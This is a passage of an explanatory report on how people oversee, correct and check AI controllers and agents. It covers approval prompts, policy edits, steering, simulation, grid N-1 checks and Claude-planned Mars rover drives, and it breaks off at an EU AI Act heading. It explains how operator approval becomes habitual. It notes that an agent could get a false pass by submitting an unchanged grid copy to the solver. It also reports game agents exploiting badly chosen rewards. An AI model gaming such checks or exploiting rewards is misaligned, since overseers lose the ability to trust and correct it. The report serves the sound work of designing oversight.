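An approval rate is even less informative when harmful requests are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A careful operator refuses eight of the harmful requests and 50 of the harmless ones. An inattentive operator refuses 58 requests at random. Both approve 94.2% of requests, but the inattentive operator will probably stop at most one harmful request.

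Rare errors also encourage habitual approval. If each request takes 20 seconds to read and one in 100 is harmful, an operator reads for an average of 33 minutes to find each harmful one. In the vehicle experiments, by contrast, the advice was wrong in one of every four or five missions, and participants learned immediately whether they had been right. Operators of a reliable agent have far less reason to stay alert. Controllers in Hurter and colleagues' study warned that once they trusted such a tool, they might carry out its suggestions without checking.

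Operators who only monitor a system may lose skill as well as attention. In Valle and colleagues' trials, the system sometimes acted on its own while the controllers monitored it. When the researchers made it malfunction, the controllers noticed and took over every time. But they were experienced and had been doing the work themselves until then, and they expected to lose that ability if they only monitored.

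Once operators approve requests automatically, asking them delays each action by a few seconds and stops almost none. It can even make the system less safe if engineers leave out other protections because they count on the operator, as Boeing counted on pilots to correct MCAS.

Developers can reduce the problem by asking operators to approve fewer actions. A shield could approve actions that are easy to undo and clearly within limits, leaving the operator with a few requests a day that deserve several minutes each. This works only if the shield's model covers the relevant dangers, since nobody will review the actions it approves.

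They can also measure whether the operator is still checking by occasionally inserting a harmful request that the system won't carry out even if the operator approves it. If an operator stops 16 out of 20, the best estimate is that they catch 80% of such requests, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The inserted requests need to be as hard to spot as real harmful ones, because an operator who catches every command to open the wrong valve may still miss a correct command sent at the wrong time.

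## How can an operator change what the system does?

An operator who refuses an AI agent's request stops one action, but the agent may make the same request again a minute later. Preventing the request permanently takes a policy edit, which is a lasting change to the controller's rules, weights or internal signals. The broader the change, the more the operator usually has to know about the controller, and the more likely the change is to affect situations nobody had in mind.

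| Change | What the operator must understand | When it takes effect | What else it may alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override or adjust one action | That the action is wrong, and what to do instead | At once | Nothing later, so the fault remains |
| Change a limit or constraint | Which limit blocks or permits the action | At the next plan or decision | Every action subject to that limit |
| Reweight the objective | How the controller trades one goal against another | At the next plan, or after retraining | Any close decision, anywhere |
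| Edit a rule or tree | Which test produced the action | When the new version loads | Every state that reaches the edited test |
| Correct a concept | What the concept's unit really responds to | At once for a fixed value, or after retraining | Every decision that uses the concept |
| Retrain on corrections | How to do the task properly | After a training run | Possibly everything |
| Alter internal signals | Which signal carries which meaning | At once | Anything else the signal carries |

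Pilots of the 737 MAX could use the trim switches to reverse one nose-down push, but this did not prevent the next one. Air traffic controllers in the MAHALO experiment also adjusted one heading at a time. In contrast, a rover planner who widens an activity's time window changes what else fits into the day. A safety driver with a second to act can only override the system. Engineers usually make the lasting changes to a learned controller.

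Reweighting the objective can change decisions unrelated to the problem the operator wanted to fix. In the earlier example of reward decomposition, braking gained 8 points for safety and lost 4 for progress and 2 for comfort, so it won by 2. Suppose passengers complain that the car is slow, and the operator doubles the weight on progress. Braking now loses by 2 (8 − 8 − 2), and the car drives on towards the hazard. The new total is also inaccurate, because the controller estimated those values assuming it would keep acting as before.

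### Fixing a braking threshold

Suppose a car's emergency braking runs on a tree with two tests:

1. Is there an object in the lane less than 15 metres ahead? If not, hold speed.
2. If there is, is the gap closing? If so, brake hard. If not, hold speed.

In a simulator, the car approaches a stopped van at 70 km/h and hits it. The log entry from when the van was 24 metres away reads "Hold speed: object at 24 m, braking starts below 15 m". This is the rule the car actually followed, and it shows the operator which number to change. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 23.6 metres to stop from 70 km/h, so the operator raises the threshold to 25 metres.

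The operator can work out exactly which decisions this changes, namely those in which an object is between 15 and 25 metres ahead and the gap is closing. The table shows four cases and a better edit.

| Situation | Threshold 15 m | Threshold 25 m | Threshold based on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped van, 50 km/h | Stops 3 m short | Stops 13 m short | Stops 3 m short |
| Stopped van, 70 km/h | Hits it at 42 km/h | Stops 1 m short | Stops 3 m short |
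| Stopped van, 90 km/h | Hits it at 71 km/h | Hits it at 54 km/h | Stops 3 m short |
| Slow traffic, 20 m gap closing at 1 m/s | Holds speed | Brakes hard | Holds speed |

Raising the threshold to 25 metres prevents the crash that prompted the change, but the car still hits the van at 90 km/h. The car also brakes hard in slow traffic when it doesn't need to, which risks a collision from behind.

The logged reason was true, but it pointed to the number when the real fault was that the tree ignores speed. The old threshold suited 50 km/h, at which the car needs 12 metres to stop and has 3 to spare. The better edit replaces the fixed number with one that depends on v, the speed in metres per second at which the gap is closing:

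brake hard if gap < v²/16 + 3

Here v²/16 is the stopping distance when braking at 8 m/s². An operator might have found this sooner by asking why the car stopped in time at 50 km/h but not at 70. The new rule still assumes that the vehicle ahead won't brake, so it needs checking before the car uses it.

The edit works only because the tree is the controller. Editing a surrogate would leave the car driving exactly as before.

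### The Pong player that watched the wrong paddle

Researchers have made similar edits to controllers that learned to play Atari games. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents called SCoBots that choose actions based on readable concepts. A program lists the objects on the screen and computes relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions based on these relations, and the researchers then use VIPER to turn the network into a decision tree.

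In Pong, two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth. The tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the height of its paddle and the height of the ball have a correlation of 0.996. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing, the agent did no better than random moves. An ordinary network that learned from the screen images failed in the same way, although its saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made it look sensible.

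To fix the agent, the researchers removed the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it, which took just under six hours. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden. It scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and the old agent scored 17.2, so nobody could have found the fault or confirmed the repair from that score.

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) corrected the same fault without retraining. Their method, INTERPRETER, copies a trained network into a short program of "if–else" tests. One of the six tests in its Pong program used the opponent's height, which the researchers replaced with the ball's height. The edited program played as well as before and kept playing well in a version of the game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The swap was unusually easy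 because the two heights had been nearly identical throughout training, so the old threshold also suited the ball. With most other pairs of quantities, an engineer would also have to find a new threshold.

Kohler and colleagues also edited a program for Seaquest, in which a submarine is supposed to rescue divers. The game gives points for shooting enemies but none for each diver saved, so the trained controller did not bring divers to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up whenever there is a diver. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. But the new line comes before all the tests for sharks and enemy submarines, so it overrides them. The rescue figures would not show whether the submarine now ran into more sharks and enemy submarines.

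Delfosse and colleagues dealt with badly chosen rewards by adding to them, and they also removed concepts that they considered unnecessary for each game:

| Game | Score before guidance | Score after guidance | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |

In the video game Kangaroo, a mother is supposed to climb up to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. When researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, the agent completed the level every time. Skiing took two attempts. They first added a reward based on the distance to the next pair of flags, but the agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, so they added a reward for speed. In Boxing, the agent got worse after they removed concepts that included the fighters' previous positions,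 so an expert can evidently be wrong about what a controller doesn't need.

The researchers made all the edits themselves, so these results show that people who know a readable controller well can repair it. Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate how easily they could correct four kinds of Pong controller. The participants rated the tree programs easiest to correct, but they did not have to correct anything. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games, but they could not control two simulated legged robots.

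### Showing the controller what to do

An operator who can't find the faulty rule can still demonstrate the right action, which requires them to know the task but almost nothing about the controller.

Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, tried this with a pair of robot arms that fold towels, pack boxes and sort wooden objects. For each task, the controller learned from 30 demonstrations to plan 100 movements at a time from camera images. The system then collects corrections while the robot works:

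1. A monitor compares the camera images and the planned movements with a memory of successful runs. If they match too poorly on two checks in a row, control passes to the operator.
2. The operator guides the robot out of trouble by moving a second pair of arms, which the robot's arms copy.
3. The controller keeps planning in the background. Once its plans match the memory on two checks in a row, it takes over again.
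4. After five successful runs, the controller retrains on its old data and the operator's corrections, in a ratio of two to one. The old data are there to stop it from forgetting what it could already do.

| Training | Average success on seven tasks | Extra time under human control, per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations only | 30.9% | – |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Two rounds of corrections, operator decides when | 68.6% | 180 s |
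| Two rounds of corrections, monitor decides when | 80.0% | 123 s |

Each task had 25 trials, so a difference of one or two successes on one task means little. Over all 175 trials, though, the monitored version succeeded 140 times and the version in which the operator chose when to take over succeeded 120 times. Tang and Zhi suggest that people hold on to the controls for too long, which fills the training data with movements the robot could already make.

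AutoIntervene uses only the operator's corrections. It doesn't explain what went wrong, though an operator hardly needs an explanation to see that a towel is badly folded. But a correction is ambiguous, because it shows the robot what to do without giving the reason. If an operator steers the arm around a red box, the robot could learn to avoid boxes, red things or that part of the table.

### Limiting how far retraining reaches

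Retraining can also damage skills that had nothing wrong with them. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, published a method in November for confining the damage. They divide the situations a car can be in into three groups:

- **Safe:** the original controller would avoid a collision from here on.
- **Recoverable:** the original controller would eventually crash, but other actions could bring the car back to a safe situation.
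- **Unrecoverable:** no series of actions leads back to a safe situation.

Only the recoverable situations are worth editing. Guan and Li freeze the original controller and train a second network to supply corrections:

new action = original action + g × correction

The gate g is 1 in recoverable situations and 0 otherwise, so in safe situations the car does exactly what it did before. The researchers tested this on 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a dataset of real city driving. For comparison, they retrained the whole controller with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenarios.

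| Controller | Unsafe scenarios repaired (of 244) | Safe scenarios still safe (of 1,464) | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1,464 | 244 |
| Gated edit | 117 (48.0%) | 1,451 (99.1%) | 140 |
| Ordinary retraining | 111 (45.5%) | 871 (59.5%) | 726 |

Ordinary retraining roughly tripled the number of unsafe scenarios, but testing only the 244 problem scenarios would have made the two methods look about equally good.

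Guan and Li prove that the edited controller avoids collisions as long as every disturbance leaves the car in a safe or recoverable situation. The proof assumes that situations are classified correctly and that each action has a predictable result. In practice, neural networks estimate the classifications, and 13 scenarios that had been safe became unsafe.

The method uses neither human correction nor explanation, and its actions can look odd. In one scenario, the car was approaching a red light when another vehicle pulled out from the side. The original controller slowed down and hit it. With three corrections lasting 2.1 seconds in total, the edited controller sped up slightly and got past. When the researchers removed either of the first two corrections, the car crashed. This test showed that the corrections mattered, but a passenger would have known only that the car accelerated at a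 junction. The gate's log records a faithful but partial reason, that the estimated safety of continuing had fallen below a threshold, and doesn't identify the vehicle responsible.

A controller's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) uses a vision-language model to draw a path for a robot's gripper on the first camera image. The controller then proposes five series of movements at a time, and the robot carries out the one that stays closest to the path. Retraining on the successful runs improved the controller by an average of 10% in simulation, again with no human corrections. Because the path affects which movements the robot makes, an operator could in principle change them by redrawing it, which would be far easier than editing a network.

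### Changing the signals inside a network

Engineers can sometimes find a controller's plan among its internal values and replace it with another. The clearest demonstration uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner.

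Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's internal values. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the player would step there later and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

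To test whether these plans caused the moves, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They changed its internal values at chosen squares:

new values = old values + w

Here w is the list of numbers that a probe associates with a meaning. The researchers added the w for "never" to squares on the short route, and the w for the right direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random numbers of about the same size instead.

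| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the player | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirect a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random numbers redirected the player about 30% of the time, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough on its own. The rest of the effect depends on what the numbers represent. The plan that the probes display is therefore a faithful explanation of the route, and an engineer can edit it directly. But Sokoban is a favourable case because each square of the grid has its own place in this network, so the researchers knew where to make the change. They also tested only 25 basic designs, rotated and mirrored to make 200 levels of each type.

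Steering is less tidy in larger models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced a way to find internal directions in robot controllers that correspond to ideas such as speed, and to strengthen them while the robot is moving, without retraining or reward. In the earlier experiment by Cercola and colleagues, steering sharply reduced the share of Alpamayo-1.5's paths that hit an obstacle, but the researchers had to supply the obstacle's exact position.

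An engineer also has to choose the right place to intervene. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could recover the models' understanding of a scene more than 99% of the time, and locates the fault in the later part of the model that produces the action. Strengthening the "obstacle" feature in such a model might not help, because the model already represents the obstacle. Coarse changes can also do harm. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes work by Grant and colleagues on five models, in which averaging the internal values across positions destroyed information needed to produce the action, even though the averaged values still looked like a good copy of the originals.

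*Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) proposes a compromise between steering and full retraining. Engineers use a few demonstrations to identify which attention heads (the parts of a network that move information from one position to another) matter for a task, then retrain only those heads. The change is permanent, but most of the network stays the same.

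### Do people make better changes when they have an explanation?

Very few controlled experiments address how operators change what a system does. Most of the user studies described so far measured whether people understood a system, trusted it, predicted it or accepted its advice. None of these guarantees a good repair. The operator in the braking example fully understood the logged reason and still chose a poor threshold.

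In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) measured the result of the change itself. Their robot arm learns from demonstrations how to carry a mug across a table. Suppose in ten demonstrations the mug never tilts more than 2 degrees, but its distance from a laptop varies from 10 to 60 centimetres. The person giving the demonstrations clearly cares about the tilt. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy keeping the mug upright to think about it.

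The researchers express this ambiguity in their model of how people choose a path:

probability of a path ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

For each feature i, φᵢ is its total along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, θᵢ drops out of the formula, so the demonstrations fit any value of θᵢ equally well. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been attending to them. It then names the feature in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations.

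Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm. Everyone knew the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions, and the researchers measured how much these improved the paths the robot preferred. An improvement of 1 on their scale equals the whole range from the worst path to the best.

| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Average change |
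|---|---|
| Gave no information | −0.018 |
| Carried the mug as it had learned to so far | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Only the explanation led to an improvement, and the difference was statistically significant. Watching the robot was no better than having no information, even though people could see its mistakes. They probably saw that something was wrong but didn't know which of the four requirements to focus on.

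The improvement was small, about 2% of the range, and may not have come entirely from better demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the learning program also gave the new demonstrations more weight as evidence about that feature. It did not do this in the other two conditions because it had no data on what people had been attending to. The main comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the explanation and the weighting it makes possible.

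The researchers also arranged for the robot to name the right feature every time. A robot that named the wrong one would draw people's attention away from the real problem, then give extra weight to the demonstrations that resulted. The robot's sentence described what it had not learned, not what had caused an action. The study is good evidence for telling people where a controller needs help, but it provides little evidence about saliency maps, counterfactuals or a car's written reasoning.

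Self-adaptive software, which adjusts its own settings while it runs, would suit further experiments. One example is the bike-sharing controller that Gajcin and colleagues studied. Two of their methods answer questions an operator might ask about what would have to happen next, or what would have had to be different in the past, for the controller to decide differently. But they scored the answers with computed measures such as speed and plausibility, which cannot show whether an operator would make a better change after reading them. Narayan did test people, but on predicting a robot's route rather than changing it.

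How researchers divide the field may be partly responsible. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Xiao, Wang and colleagues, sorts the work into learning from feedback, learning from demonstrations, shared control, asking people questions, and explanation. AutoIntervene fits the first four categories reasonably well without showing anyone a reason, while most work on explanation stops once a person has read the explanation.

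A more direct experiment would give all participants the same faulty controller and the same means of changing it. Some would see a faithful explanation, some a plausible but false one, and some none. The researchers would then test each edited controller in situations its editor never saw, including many that the original handled well. Without these tests, the operator who raised the braking threshold to 25 metres would get a perfect score just for preventing the crash at 70 km/h.

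## How is a change checked before it takes effect?

The operator who replaced the 15-metre braking threshold with one based on speed had understood the fault, and the car now stops 3 metres short of a stationary van. But the change made another kind of crash worse. Suppose the car is following a van at 72 km/h, 20 metres behind it, and the van brakes hard. The gap closes slowly at first, so under the new rule the car doesn't brake for almost 1.5 seconds, and it hits the van with a speed difference of 42 km/h. Under the original rule, it would have braked sooner and the difference would have been 22 km/h.

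An unfaithful reason can lead an engineer to change the wrong part of the system. If a car that brakes for shadows displays "braking for cyclist", the engineer may make the cyclist detector less sensitive. The car will then still brake for shadows, and it will be more likely to miss a real cyclist.

Small adjustments can also add up. Suppose engineers trim half a metre from the 3-metre margin each time passengers complain about early braking. After six edits there is no margin left, although no version differed much from the one before. Engineers would notice this only if they also compared each version with a fixed baseline.

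Operators can also lose track of which version or mode is active. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 had no indication that retracting the flaps would switch MCAS back on. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for versioned policies, logs that reveal tampering, and status indicators that distinguish normal from degraded or unsafe operation. Displaying the version number and mode together would let an operator see whether a recent edit is in force.

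No single check catches all these problems, so engineers combine several, usually starting with the cheapest.

### Replaying the log

In a replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the edited controller and list every moment when its action differs from the old controller's. This is quick and shows how much of the controller's behavior the edit changes. If an edit meant for emergencies changes 300 of 10,000 logged decisions and 200 of those are in slow traffic, the engineers know there is a problem before the edited controller drives the car.

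But a replay cannot show what the changed actions would lead to. In the recording, the car that approached a stopped van at 70 km/h braked 15 metres from it, while the speed-based rule brakes at 26.6 metres. One second after the new rule brakes, the edited car would be 11 metres from the van and travelling at 41 km/h. At the same moment in the recording, the car is 8 metres away and travelling at 58 km/h. From the first changed action onwards, the log shows a drive that would not have happened, so it can't show whether the edited car stops in time.

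Logs can also mislead in another way, if the old controller rarely varied its actions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a learned controller for the plants that chill water for air conditioning in large buildings. It predicts how much energy each possible action would use and picks one that should use little. Its first training data came from a rule-based controller, made by the building-equipment company Trane, that had kept many settings constant. BCOOLER's network could predict energy use well from the conditions alone, so its predictions often did not depend on the actions at all and were little help in choosing one.

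Luo and colleagues found the fault with what was in effect an intervention test. They took a recorded moment when, for example, two chillers were running, changed the number to one and kept everything else fixed. They then compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected from engineering knowledge and past data. They built similar tests for a few dozen relationships, and the combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The team accepted some changes that improved this score even though they increased the ordinary prediction error.

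### What 300 clean runs can show

A simulator can show the consequences of a changed action. It would reveal the crash with the braking van immediately, but only if the simulated scenario included a van that brakes.

Simulated tests are often least realistic in how other road users behave. In the scenario where Guan and Li's edited car sped up to get past a vehicle pulling out from the side, that vehicle repeated its recorded movements whatever the car did, which made the comparison with the original controller fair. But the edited car got past with only 53 centimetres to spare, and a real driver who saw it accelerate might have stopped or hurried.

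Even with a perfect simulator, a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an edited threshold changes 300 of 10,000 logged decisions. The engineers use a simulator to generate many more situations of the affected kind, run a random sample of 300, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent runs would be about 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so 1% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. For any large number n of runs without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n.

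That bound may be far too high for a critical action. If each of 1,000 cars meets one affected situation a day, a failure rate of 1% means ten failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure in 100,000, or about one every 100 days across the fleet, takes roughly 300,000 clean runs.

The runs also have to be independent. The 300 changed decisions in the log may come from only a handful of events, so rerunning those moments would test the same events many times. The bound applies only to the situations the simulator generates. If the van in front never brakes in the simulation, even 300,000 clean runs provide no evidence about what happens when it does.

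Testing a change on a sample of scenarios can miss damage. Guan and Li's edit made 13 of 1,464 previously safe scenarios unsafe, and a random sample of 300 of those scenarios would have had a one in 20 chance of including none of the 13.

### Grid agents and the power-flow solver

Sometimes a program can test every case on a list rather than just a sample of them. A power-flow solver calculates how much electricity each line in a grid will carry, given what the power stations produce and customers use. Grid operators use it for N-1 analysis, which checks whether the grid would stay within its limits after losing any single component.

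Suppose three identical power lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, together carry 180 megawatts, and an AI agent proposes switching one off for maintenance. The other two would carry 90 each, so a simple calculation shows no overload. The N-1 analysis then simulates losing one of those two, which would leave a single line carrying 180 megawatts. That exceeds the line's limit, so the proposal fails regardless of the agent's argument for it.

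*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a first step towards such a system at RTE, which runs the French transmission grid. A planning agent built on a language model breaks a request into steps. After a person approves the plan, other agents carry it out by calling RTE's simulation software. In preliminary tests on standard benchmark grids and RTE's full-size grids, an agent loaded a network, set up the failures, ran the N-1 analysis and retrieved the results. The paper gives no success rates, and the tests did not measure how often the solver would detect a bad proposal. The system is not yet in operational use.

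The solver is a valuable check because its arithmetic does not depend on the agent's reasoning. But the agent still chooses which network and which failures to submit, and it summarises the results. If it submits a copy of the grid without the proposed change, the solver will correctly pass that copy without testing the change. RTE's software therefore keeps track of the modified network from one call to the next. It can also export the study as an ordinary program, which would let an engineer rerun the calculation without the agent.

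Picault and Goubet want a person to explicitly validate every critical action. They would also match each user's tools to their job, so grid operators could not use the tools that alter the grid's structure.

### Proving that an edit is safe

An N-1 analysis covers every failure on its list, while a proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. When the edited rule is simple, a proof may need only a little algebra. To deal with the braking van, the operator could replace the closing speed with the speeds of both vehicles:

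brake hard if gap < (u² − w²)/16 + 3

Here u is the car's speed and w is the van's, both in metres per second. If both brake at 8 m/s², the car needs u²/16 metres to stop and the van needs w²/16. The gap shrinks by the difference between these distances, and 3 metres remain. In the scene at 72 km/h, the car would start braking after 0.85 seconds and stop 3 metres short. The same argument holds for every combination of speeds, provided the initial gap was large enough.

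Engineers also have to state their assumptions when they write out a proof. Here they assume that the car reacts instantly and that the road is dry. A controller that checks the gap ten times a second can react a tenth of a second late, which uses up 2 metres of the 3-metre margin at 72 km/h and all of it above 108 km/h. If the brakes slow the car at only 5 m/s² on a wet road, it hits a stationary van at 39 km/h.

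For larger problems, a program can do the checking, as in the risk calculation behind the shields that Rieder and colleagues build. Engineers can rarely prove as much about a large neural network directly. A shield avoids this problem because its guarantee does not depend on the controller, so it still holds after engineers edit the controller.

### Limits that no edit can cross

Google's data centres used the same principle with simpler limits. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that read thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain and checked the rest against limits set by the data centre's operators. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits before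 carrying it out. Retraining the prediction network in the cloud would not change those local limits.

If the AI broke a safety limit anyway, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, and the conventional on-site rules would take over smoothly.

BCOOLER, the later controller for commercial buildings, had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings such as temperatures. Software can guarantee that a controller never requests a setting outside a given range. It can't guarantee what a temperature will be in 15 minutes, because that depends on a prediction. BCOOLER therefore used several networks and allowed an action only if

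average prediction + α × disagreement ≤ limit

where the disagreement is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions and α controls how cautious the system is. Suppose the limit on the water temperature is 7.0°C, the average prediction is 6.8°C, the standard deviation is 0.3°C and α is 1. The total is 7.1°C, so BCOOLER rules the action out.

The limits themselves can be wrong. The building managers had never had to write theirs down so precisely, and some combinations left BCOOLER with no permitted action. In other cases, BCOOLER would have chosen the same action as the old rule-based controller, but its limits ruled that action out. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to find and relax the limits responsible.

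Relaxing a limit deserves more checking than most edits, because every later version of the controller can use the extra freedom. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that JPL's engineers ran thousands of simulations before they raised the Perseverance rover's tilt limit to 24 degrees and cut its belly clearance to 20 centimetres.

### Releasing a change in stages

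A change that has passed these checks can still fail in the real world, so engineers first release it where a failure would do little damage. They may limit how many machines receive it or what it may do. Google started in 2016 with a system that only made recommendations, which operators carried out by hand. The 2018 system acted directly but within a narrow range, which Google planned to widen later. Gamble and Gao report that the system's improvement over past performance grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months, and that Google accepted smaller savings for the sake of safety by keeping the range narrow.

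Engineers can also run a new version alongside the old one, without giving it control, and record what it would have done. This tests the new version on live data, but it has the same weakness as a replay, because the new version's choices don't affect what happens next.

In live trials on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, BCOOLER alternated daily with Trane's controller for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within its limits about as often as Trane's controller did. But equipment, sensors and software all changed during the trials, so the team could not measure how much each of its improvements had contributed.

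These comparisons are better controlled than Google's, which used the data centres' own past performance as the baseline. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two buildings as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling. It leaves out Google's data centres unless a public primary source shows that their controller used reinforcement learning. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings in data centres are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save.

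A small release also takes a long time to reveal rare failures. If ten cars receive the edited braking rule and each meets one affected situation a day, a month without failures gives 300 cases. That puts the same 1% upper bound on the failure rate as before, though now from real cases.

Engineers also need to be able to undo the change. A rollback restores the previous version, ideally in response to a trigger they chose before the release, such as one unexplained hard stop. It works best soon after the release, because conditions around the system change. Luo and colleagues found that recalibrating a plant's temperature sensors made the readings jump. A model from before the recalibration could give wrong results on the new values, so engineers could not assume the old version was still safe because it had worked before.

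### Two drives on Mars

People who plan a Mars rover's drive have to check the plan before they send the commands. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach the rover, so they find out about a mistake only after the rover has made it, and they can't undo the drive. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the example of NASA's Spirit rover, which drove into sand in 2009 and never moved again.

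On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model received images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints, fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions. According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers also supplied what they had learned from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language.

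The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was done to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route.

People also reviewed the plans and made only minor changes. Anthropic describes one, where the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the rover drivers divided that part of the route more finely. JPL does not mention the change in its account and describes the route as created without the input of human route planners. That description fits the first draft better than the plan the rover received.

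The reviewers improved the plan because they had evidence that the planner lacked. Claude could not have found that evidence by criticizing its own draft, and a simulation that used only the orbital data could have lacked it too. A second person adds much less if they only read the first person's explanation and agree that it sounds reasonable.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. Two successes alone are weak evidence of reliability, since they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. The case for sending the commands rested on the simulation and the review.

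The approval also did not cover every movement, because the rover steers around obstacles between waypoints by itself. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a tool called Caspian that draws the paths the rover considered from moment to moment during the second drive. Rover planners use it to see why the rover chose one path over the others.

Anthropic reports that the engineers estimated using Claude would halve route-planning time. Checking would then be a larger share of the work. For example, if planning takes four hours and checking takes two, halving the planning time raises checking from a third of the total to half, and makes it the obvious place to save more time. In October 2026, Verma wrote that the team was still exploring route proposals from generative AI.

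### When the operator has only seconds

Operators can usually move a machine to a safe state at once, while lasting edits wait for the full set of checks. A safety driver with one second to act, for example, can't run a simulation or ask a colleague. This approach works because engineers have tested the safe state in advance, so the operator only has to decide when to use it. An operator who took a Google data centre out of AI control returned it to rules that the industry already used. Rieder and colleagues likewise suggest that designers can choose a fixed action, such as braking or landing, for situations in which every option is too risky.

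Choosing a safe state can be difficult. A car can safely stop on an empty street but not on a level crossing, and a data centre can't just switch off its cooling. The 737 MAX's cutout switches could stop MCAS but didn't reverse the trim it had already applied. A safe state needs at least as much testing as an edit, because operators will use it when other things are already going wrong.

Some problems call for more than a stop but can't wait for a new version. Engineers can prepare by testing a few temporary settings, such as a lower top speed or a longer following distance, that an operator can turn on at once. Even cautious settings should be tested, because a very strict limit can block useful actions, as the zero-risk shield did. Each setting should expire, for instance at the end of a shift, so that forgotten ones don't pile up.

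Engineers can also treat an override as a report of a fault. If the system records what the operator did and what the sensors read at the time, engineers can turn the override into a test that every later version has to pass.

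## What do laws and standards require?

Engineers at Google and JPL chose most of their own checks, but a law can require a company to record what its controller did, tell users how the controller works, and give someone the power to stop it. Most such rules for AI are new, and several are not yet in force.

### Which machines the EU's AI Act covers

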